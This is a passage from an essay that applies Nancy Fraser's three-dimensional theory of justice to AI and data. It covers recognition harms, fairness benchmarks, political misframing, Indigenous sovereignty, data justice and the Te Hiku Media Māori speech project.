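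The study also helps distinguish inaccuracy from injustice. White people had the worst score on the question about life in America, but a clumsy imitation of a white person does little to lower white people's standing. Blind people have a stronger complaint because sighted people have often spoken for them, and researchers have used blindfolded volunteers in their place. Suppose a bus company redesigns its stops after consulting a thousand simulated blind passengers. Even if every answer were accurate, real blind passengers would have lost their chance to object, bargain or change their minds. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson agree that fixing the technical faults would still leave the question of whom to exclude from direct contact.

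### Damage to a person's sense of self

Rosalie Waelen, a philosopher of technology, follows Taylor and Honneth in judging AI by its effects on how people relate to themselves. *The struggle for recognition in the age of facial recognition technology* (Waelen, 2022) argues that a system which repeatedly misidentifies people, or sorts them in ways that clash with their sense of who they are, can harm their self-respect and self-esteem. Some errors, such as a misspelled name in a passport, are not misrecognition.

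*The Struggle for AI's Recognition* (Waelen and Wieczorek, 2022) applies Honneth's three forms of recognition (love, respect and esteem) to gender bias in AI. Apple's health software long had no way to record menstruation. This neglected women's needs, which is a failure of love in Honneth's sense and threatens self-confidence. Digital assistants with female names and servile manners weaken respect, because they may teach women to stay pleasant however others speak to them. Hiring software that penalises time spent raising children denies esteem for that contribution to society.

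Honneth's theory concerns relations between people, so it may seem not to apply to a device such as a phone, which can't respect anyone. Waelen and Wieczorek answer that AI passes on relations of recognition that already exist in society, much as a court does. Fraser doesn't need this argument, because she looks for norms in institutions and doesn't ask who is doing the recognising.

The larger difference is in what each side has to prove. Waelen and Wieczorek admit that it is "a strong claim" that such systems damage women's self-esteem, and they call for studies to test it. Their evidence comes from research on related technologies, such as a finding that comparing oneself with others on Instagram lowers self-esteem. On Fraser's account, a woman who laughs at her servile digital assistant can still object to it if its design helps to sustain a norm that women serve. Faulty face analysis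 can also wrong people who never learn of it. In one study that Waelen and Wieczorek cite, commercial software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, against 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

Their approach is better suited to private harms. A lonely teenager may talk to a chatbot every night, and if it keeps treating his disability as a tragedy, he may come to see himself that way. Fraser would have difficulty calling this misrecognition, because no public institution need be involved and the chatbot may not treat anyone else like this. But a developer should still want to know about the harm.

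Both approaches lead to similar advice. Waelen and Wieczorek recommend better training data, assistants without a default gender and more women on design teams, but they think these measures won't be enough unless society also changes how it grants recognition.

### What developers can do without a formula

Fraser holds that people have to judge parity by argument, and Engelmann and Susser quote her remark that no "algorithmic metric or method" can calculate it. This is a serious drawback for developers, because an engineer who has to approve a model by Friday can't wait for a public debate. A company that dislikes the likely verdict can also say that the debate is still going on. Even existing measures are hard to use. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports interviews with 12 people who test language systems for representational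 harms. They wanted to use published tests but often couldn't. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) found that some of the obstacles were specific to this kind of harm, whose meaning varies between languages and cultures. Fraser's standard might seem to make matters worse, since it comes with no test.

The best reply is that choosing a norm and checking whether a system follows it are different tasks, and Fraser's point applies to the first. No formula can determine the fair speed for a street with a school on it, but once the council has set a limit, a camera can check whether drivers obey it.

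Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, show what such tests could look like. They reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike. A model could do well on these and still make Gemini's mistake, which the researchers attribute to a failure to distinguish fair differentiation from prejudice. They therefore wrote eight new sets of 2,000 questions each, in which the right answer distinguishes between groups for only half the questions in each set. One question is which item a shop with a no-hats rule may forbid a job applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religion.

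For questions where groups differ, let A be the number of times the model picks the right group, B the number of times it picks the wrong one, and C the number of times it says there is no difference. Its score for difference awareness is:

A / (A + B + C)

A model that always treats groups alike scores 0, and one that guesses scores about a third. A model could score well by distinguishing between groups every time, so a second measure penalises it for doing so when it shouldn't.

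Four of the eight sets test facts and four test values, and the researchers state the values openly. One set, for example, is based on the view that a false assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype. Someone who disagrees can say so and leave that set out. The public can therefore debate specific values, as Engelmann and Susser want, and engineers can still get a score quickly.

Developers can also act on a bad score. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler than working out which differences matter. Making models identify the relevant differences before deciding improved results on four sets of tests and ten models. Fraser likewise asks people to find the obstacle to parity before they choose between equal and special treatment.

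Multiple-choice questions can't measure how years of pictures affect a group's standing. Whether a depiction is right can also depend on its purpose. If a care agency uses an image generator to illustrate a recruitment leaflet for home-care aides and every picture shows a woman, men may conclude that the job isn't for them. But a trade union's report on the aides' low pay would hide the fact that the underpaid are mostly women if its pictures showed as many men. A developer could make the generator follow the user's stated purpose and measure how often it does. When users state no purpose, somebody has to choose a default, and the aides have at least as good a claim to be heard on that choice as the company's engineers.

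## Deciding who has a say, in politics and over data

The home-care aides could win good pay and full respect and still have no vote on the rules they work under. In a note to the 1996 Tanner Lectures, Fraser suggested that political obstacles to parity might be a separate category, and considered calling it "marginalization" or "exclusion". Max Weber had distinguished class, status and party, and she had so far used only the first two. She left the political obstacles for another occasion.

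Fraser later explained that around 2003 she noticed how many movements were protesting injustices that crossed borders. In her own work she had assumed that people make claims of justice on their fellow citizens, and so had "inadvertently ratified" that view. She proposed a theory with three dimensions in a Berlin talk in November 2004, *Re-Framing Justice for a Globalizing World*, and set it out in full in the 2005 essay.

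In the essay, Fraser criticises what she calls the Keynesian-Westphalian frame, in which citizens owe justice to one another and their own state provides it. People arguing about justice mostly assumed this frame from 1945 to the 1970s. The name refers to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, the conventional starting date for a system of sovereign territorial states, and to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wanted governments to steer their national economies. The frame works for a dispute over pensions but works badly for a garment worker in Bangladesh whose wages depend on foreign buyers and international trade rules.

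Fraser adds a third slogan: "No redistribution or recognition without representation." She reasons that every claim of justice assumes an answer to who may make claims on whom. That shows only that a political question is always present. To show that political injustice is a separate kind of injustice, she needs cases in which people have enough money and respect but still can't take part as peers.

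### Unfair rules and wrong borders

Suppose a city has ten districts, and each elects one councillor. In every district, 30 per cent of voters belong to a linguistic minority that is as rich and as well regarded as the majority but wants different things from the council. The majority wins all ten seats at every election. Fraser calls this *ordinary-political misrepresentation*, meaning that the rules for making decisions deny some members of a community an equal voice. (The word has nothing to do here with inaccurate pictures of people.)

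Proportional representation would give the minority three seats, and cumulative voting, which Fraser also mentions, could do the same. Under cumulative voting for a citywide council of ten, each voter gets ten votes and may give them all to one candidate. A group with more than 3/11 of the voters, about 27 per cent, can be sure of three seats if it divides its votes evenly among three candidates. The case for changing the rules depends on the same people losing every time, because losing an election isn't an injustice in itself.

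Fraser's other main kind of political injustice is *misframing*, in which a community's borders wrongly exclude people from making claims within it. Fraser says that belonging to another state doesn't remove the injustice if that state can't deal with the matter at issue. A migrant aide from the Philippines who works in Toronto may vote in Philippine elections, but the Philippine parliament can't set her wages. Stateless people are worse off because they can't make claims of justice anywhere and have to hope for charity.

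People can respond to misframing by asking for different borders, as a nation does when it seeks its own state. Fraser calls this response affirmative because those who make it accept that territory should determine who counts. In a transformative response, people question that principle, though they need not seek to abolish states. Pacific islanders threatened by rising seas, for example, already have states, and no new border around their islands would give them a say over emissions elsewhere.

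Someone also has to set the borders of a dispute. When governments and elites keep that decision to themselves, they commit a further injustice that Fraser calls *meta-political misrepresentation*. She saw a partial remedy in the World Social Forum, where activists from many countries met to argue about such questions. But the forum can't bind governments, and its participants aren't elected.

### From "all affected" to "all subjected"

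In the 2005 essay, Fraser favoured replacing territory with the *all-affected principle* as the test of who counts. Under this principle, everyone affected by an institution has standing to make claims of justice about it. By the time she published *Scales of Justice* in 2008, she had given this up for two reasons. Almost everything affects everyone to some degree, so the principle gives everyone in the world standing on every question. It also tends to leave the decision to social scientists, who would have to measure the effects, although their accounts of who affects whom rest on contested assumptions about history and society.

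She replaced it with the *all-subjected principle*, which gives everyone subject to a structure of governance standing in relation to it. A structure of governance is any body whose enforceable rules shape much of how people deal with one another, including states, the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. Fraser rejected citizenship as the test because using it means accepting whatever exclusions already exist. She also rejected shared humanity, because it gives everyone a say in everything, regardless of how people are actually related.

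The two principles give different results for people connected to the migrant aide. The aide's daughter in Manila is subject to the Canadian visa rules that keep her from joining her mother. The shopkeeper who sells the daughter groceries gains when the aide sends more money home, but the visa rules don't govern anything he does. The all-affected principle gives both of them standing to complain about the rules. The all-subjected principle gives standing only to the daughter, which seems right.

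Pollution is a harder case. If a factory poisons a river that flows into the next country, the people downstream are harmed but aren't subject to the law that permits the discharge. If no treaty covers the river, they seem to have no claim, because nobody has made rules to protect them. Fraser could answer that the system of sovereign states is a structure of governance, since it gives the upstream country sole control of the factory. That would give the people downstream a claim, but everyone on earth is subject to the system of states, so the new principle becomes nearly as broad as the old one.

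Standing also doesn't necessarily include a vote. Fraser's principle entitles the daughter to equal consideration but doesn't settle whether she should take part in a Canadian election. Fraser wants new global institutions, elected and able to make binding decisions, to determine who is subject to what, but she says little about how they would work.

### Needing justice in order to agree on it

These institutions would face a problem already found in every democracy. Fraser uses parity to judge procedures as well as results, and counts rules as legitimate if everyone concerned could accept them after a debate among peers. So citizens have to work out together what parity requires, but they can do this fairly only if they already have parity. The aides can't argue on equal terms about their working hours if those hours keep them away from the meeting.

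Fraser admits that the result can be a vicious circle, in which people with less power have less voice and so lose more power. She hopes to turn it into a "virtuous spiral", in which modest reforms, like Gorz's nonreformist reforms, give a movement's members a little more voice each time and lead to larger reforms. On this view, debate at first only has to be "good enough" to reduce inequality somewhat, so that the next debate is fairer. She insisted that such spirals are possible but didn't expect many soon.

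Simon Thompson accepts that justice and democracy depend on each other but argues in *On the Circularity of Democratic Justice* that Fraser doesn't explain how a society escapes the vicious circle. She relies partly on people's ability to step back from a debate and ask whether it is fair. Thompson replies that those in power must also know whom the rules harm, have the means to act, and want to change the rules. A party that benefits from winner-take-all elections, for example, has little reason to want to change them.

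Fraser also relies on "counter-publics", where excluded people develop their own account of what is wrong. Feminists in such circles coined "date rape" and "sexual harassment", which let women name injuries that existing language had hidden. Thompson doubts that people without power can get those who have it to listen, particularly across borders, where no institution has to respond.

His doubt is reasonable as a warning, but excluded people have sometimes succeeded. In 1893 nearly 32,000 women in New Zealand signed a petition for the vote, and an all-male parliament elected only by men granted it that year. The women did have some money, education and freedom to organise, which fits Fraser's claim that partial parity can be enough to start with. The case doesn't show that people with none of these things could do the same.

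Thompson proposes that only a super-majority should be able to change the minimum conditions of fair debate. These might include a minimum wage, universal suffrage and freedom from the kinds of contempt that seriously damage people's chances in life. Citizens would decide everything else by ordinary means, including whether to pursue full parity. They could choose John Rawls's principles of justice if they found them more convincing than Fraser's.

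This would stop a democracy from voting away the conditions it depends on. It would help less in a society that has never had those conditions, because someone would first have to adopt the protections, and the people who most need them have the least power to do so. Super-majority rules can also protect an injustice that is already in the constitution. The proposal also leaves open who belongs to the majority, so a country could protect fair debate among its citizens and still exclude the migrant aides.

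### Equality inside whose state?

Some peoples object to having been included. When Canada offers an Indigenous nation equal standing in Canadian institutions, it assumes it has authority over that nation and its land. The nation may never have agreed to that authority.

Glen Coulthard, a Yellowknives Dene political theorist, argues against the politics of recognition in general. *Subjects of Empire* (Coulthard, 2007) begins with Hegel's story of a master and a slave, in which the master needs the slave's recognition and so has a reason to move towards equality. Coulthard follows Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer from Martinique, who replied that a colonial master wants work from the slave, not recognition. The Canadian state needs Indigenous peoples' land, labour and resources, so it can grant them recognition on its own terms without needing theirs in return.

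Coulthard's main example is the Supreme Court of Canada, which held in *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997) that governments may infringe Aboriginal rights for a "compelling and substantial" purpose. The court's list of possible purposes included mining, forestry, hydroelectric power and the settlement of foreign populations. He says the court protected some cultural practices but never questioned how Canada came to have sovereignty over the people who practise them.

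Coulthard doesn't direct this argument at Fraser by name. His criticism of her, here and in *The Politics of Recognition in Colonial Contexts*, a chapter of his 2014 book, concerns psychology. Colonised people may come to accept the contempt others show them, and this damage can persist after institutions change. He argues that Fraser's status model risks leaving this damage untouched. Her reasons for not making claimants prove such damage still hold, but a community may need its own schools, ceremonies or healing programmes to repair it, even after every discriminatory law has gone.

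The point about sovereignty is harder for her to answer. In 1996 Fraser set aside movements for national recognition and distinguished demands for sovereignty from demands for parity within a state. Her later theory seems to have room for demands for sovereignty, since it treats borders as open to dispute. But she defines misframing as wrongful exclusion, which doesn't cover people who object to being included in a state. The all-subjected principle has a similar gap, because it gives the people whom Canada governs a say in how it governs them but doesn't address whether it should govern them at all.

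*Participatory Parity and Indigenous Decolonization Struggles* (Elliott, 2016) argues that Indigenous claimants can use Fraser's standard of participatory parity to expose unfair terms of debate. In Canada's modern treaty negotiations, for example, the state alone decides much of the process and which forms of self-government are permissible, so the two sides do not negotiate as peers. But Elliott concludes that parity remains ambiguous as a tool for decolonisation, because it comes from Western political thought and Fraser makes it the standard by which people must justify every other idea of justice, including Indigenous ones. He thinks the main benefit of parity is that it brings this ambiguity into the open.

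The theory's Western origin isn't a decisive objection, since a theory may be true wherever it comes from. Who applies it is a more serious question. In 1978 the United States Supreme Court ruled on a case about the Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe that admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. The rule violates parity, but that doesn't mean a federal court should strike it down, and the justices left the decision to the tribe. Fraser holds that communities get no "green light to oppress individuals", but she also allows that a small group may sometimes do best to withdraw into an arena it controls. To hold both views, she would have to say that a people can be wrong about its members' rights and still be the proper body to correct the error.

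### What data justice takes from Fraser

Companies and governments now use records of what people do to make rules about them. Since 2016, American federal law has required states to have home-care aides electronically record where and when each visit begins and ends if the visit is paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Many aides use a phone app that logs their location. Researchers use the term *data justice* for the question of what people are owed when others collect and use data about them.

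Linnet Taylor's *What Is Data Justice?* (2017) proposed three parts. *Visibility* covers both privacy and being counted when it matters. *Engagement with technology* covers a share in the benefits of data and the freedom to refuse a technology. *Non-discrimination* includes the power to challenge bias as well as protection from it. Her main philosophical source is Amartya Sen's work on capabilities, so her three parts don't correspond neatly to Fraser's dimensions. A rough match, applied to the aides' app, might look like this:

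| Fraser's dimension | Nearest ideas in Linnet Taylor's framework | What to ask about the app |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | A share in the benefits of data | Do aides lose pay when the app fails, and who keeps the money it saves? |
| Recognition | Visibility on fair terms; protection from discrimination | Does constant tracking treat aides as suspects when other health workers go untracked? |
| Political representation | Freedom to refuse; power to challenge | Did aides and their clients have any say over what the app records? |

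Fraser's framework is most likely to miss privacy. She lists invisibility among the forms of misrecognition, but a migrant without papers may want to be visible to a hospital and not to the police. Fraser's rule that the remedy should fit the harm can cover this case, but only if someone thinks to ask whether a person wants to be visible, and to whom. Linnet Taylor's framework includes that question from the start.

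Other researchers use Fraser directly. In a 2018 working paper on social justice in an age of datafication, Lina Dencik, Fieke Jansen and Philippa Metcalfe took up her later questions about what justice concerns, who counts and how people should settle disputes over both. These questions suit data well because people often can't tell who holds information about them or where to complain. Jonathan Cinnamon's *Social Injustice in Surveillance Capitalism* (2017) uses all three of Fraser's dimensions of justice to criticise companies that accumulate personal data. In 2019 an international group of Indigenous researchers published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They don't derive these from Fraser, but "authority to control" goes further than a right to be heard because it gives the decision to the people concerned.

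### When being asked changes nothing

AI developers increasingly invite the public to take part in design. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* mentions PRISM, a project that collects preferences about chatbots' answers from many populations. These preferences can make a model less narrow, but the company still decides how to use them.

Jonne Maas and Aarón Moreno Inglés argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* (2024) that the aim should be to empower the people a system affects, not just include them in its design. Participation is only token when the developer keeps every decision that matters. If the agency behind the aides' app asks three aides about the colour of its buttons but not about location tracking, it has consulted them without changing their position.

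Fraser's two main kinds of political injustice help to show what else can go wrong, although applying them to AI design goes beyond her own texts. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. The votes shaped that model, but the company still decided whether to use the principles in its products, so the voters had no binding power. People in other countries who use the company's chatbots are also subject to its rules but had no vote, and counting the American votes more fairly would not solve either problem.

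Giving every user a binding vote would go too far for most decisions. Few people want to vote on an app's menus, and those with more free time would dominate the result. The case for shared control is strongest where a system affects people's livelihood or standing and they can't easily leave it. The aides meet both conditions, because refusing the app means losing their jobs.

### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

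Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, with an archive of recordings of native speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language. The station set out to build software that could transcribe them, rather than wait for a technology company to do it, and asked the public to read phrases aloud. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that roughly 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days. This produced 310 hours of speech matched with text, and a first model that was 86 per cent accurate. By 2024 accuracy for te reo had risen to 92 per cent.

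Te Hiku looks after the recordings under its Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. The station regards itself as the data's guardian, not its owner. It gives access only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values, stay within the speakers' consent, and return any benefits to Māori. It explains this approach in terms of Māori custom and the history of colonisation. Applying Fraser's three dimensions to this case is new, and the station might not accept her terms.

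**Distribution.** Lionbridge, an American company, offered $45 an hour for recordings of te reo, and Te Hiku turned it down. At that rate, all 310 hours would have cost about $14,000, and Lionbridge could then have sold speech products back to the speakers indefinitely. The licence preserves the chance for Māori to earn that future income, but it doesn't ensure that any particular speaker gains. Someone who needed the $45 might reasonably have preferred to sell.

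**Recognition.** For generations, New Zealand schools punished children for speaking Māori. Software that works only in English reinforces the idea that public life happens in English, even if its makers don't intend this. A good transcription tool makes te reo Māori an ordinary language for captions, searches and schoolwork. But a foreign company's tool could do the same if it were accurate enough, so recognition alone doesn't explain why Te Hiku insists on control.

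**Political representation.** In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Its paper lists 1,381 hours labelled as Māori, but the true amount may be much smaller, since the company found that most of the audio labelled as Welsh was in English. Staff at Te Hiku, a Māori broadcaster, objected that nobody had asked Māori for permission. Their complaint is about who decides whether the recordings are used, so neither better accuracy nor free access would resolve it. The case therefore supports Fraser's view that political injustice is distinct from economic and cultural injustice.

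It also tests her two principles of inclusion. Whisper clearly affects Māori speakers. It is less clear that they are *subject* to OpenAI, since many have never used its products. The better argument is that they are subject to copyright law, which protects whoever owns a recording but gives a people no rights in its language. Governments agreed the international copyright treaties without separate Māori representation, which is misframing in Fraser's sense. The licence can't correct this, because it binds only the organisations that sign it, not a company that collects audio from the open web.

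Coulthard would probably admire a people for building its own institution instead of waiting for recognition. He might also worry about the money, since the New Zealand government has committed about NZ$13 million to Te Hiku's language technology and could decline to renew it. The state's authority is disputed in New Zealand too. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission of inquiry into Māori claims, found that the northern chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. The government replied that the Crown has sovereignty regardless.

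Fraser's standard also applies within the community. Te Hiku is accountable to the tribes of the far north, but the language belongs to Māori everywhere, including the many who live in Australia. Some Māori may want the recordings open to any developer, while others may want them closed even to friendly ones. A guardian needs a way to hear all of them, and to answer a speaker who has changed her mind about her own recording.
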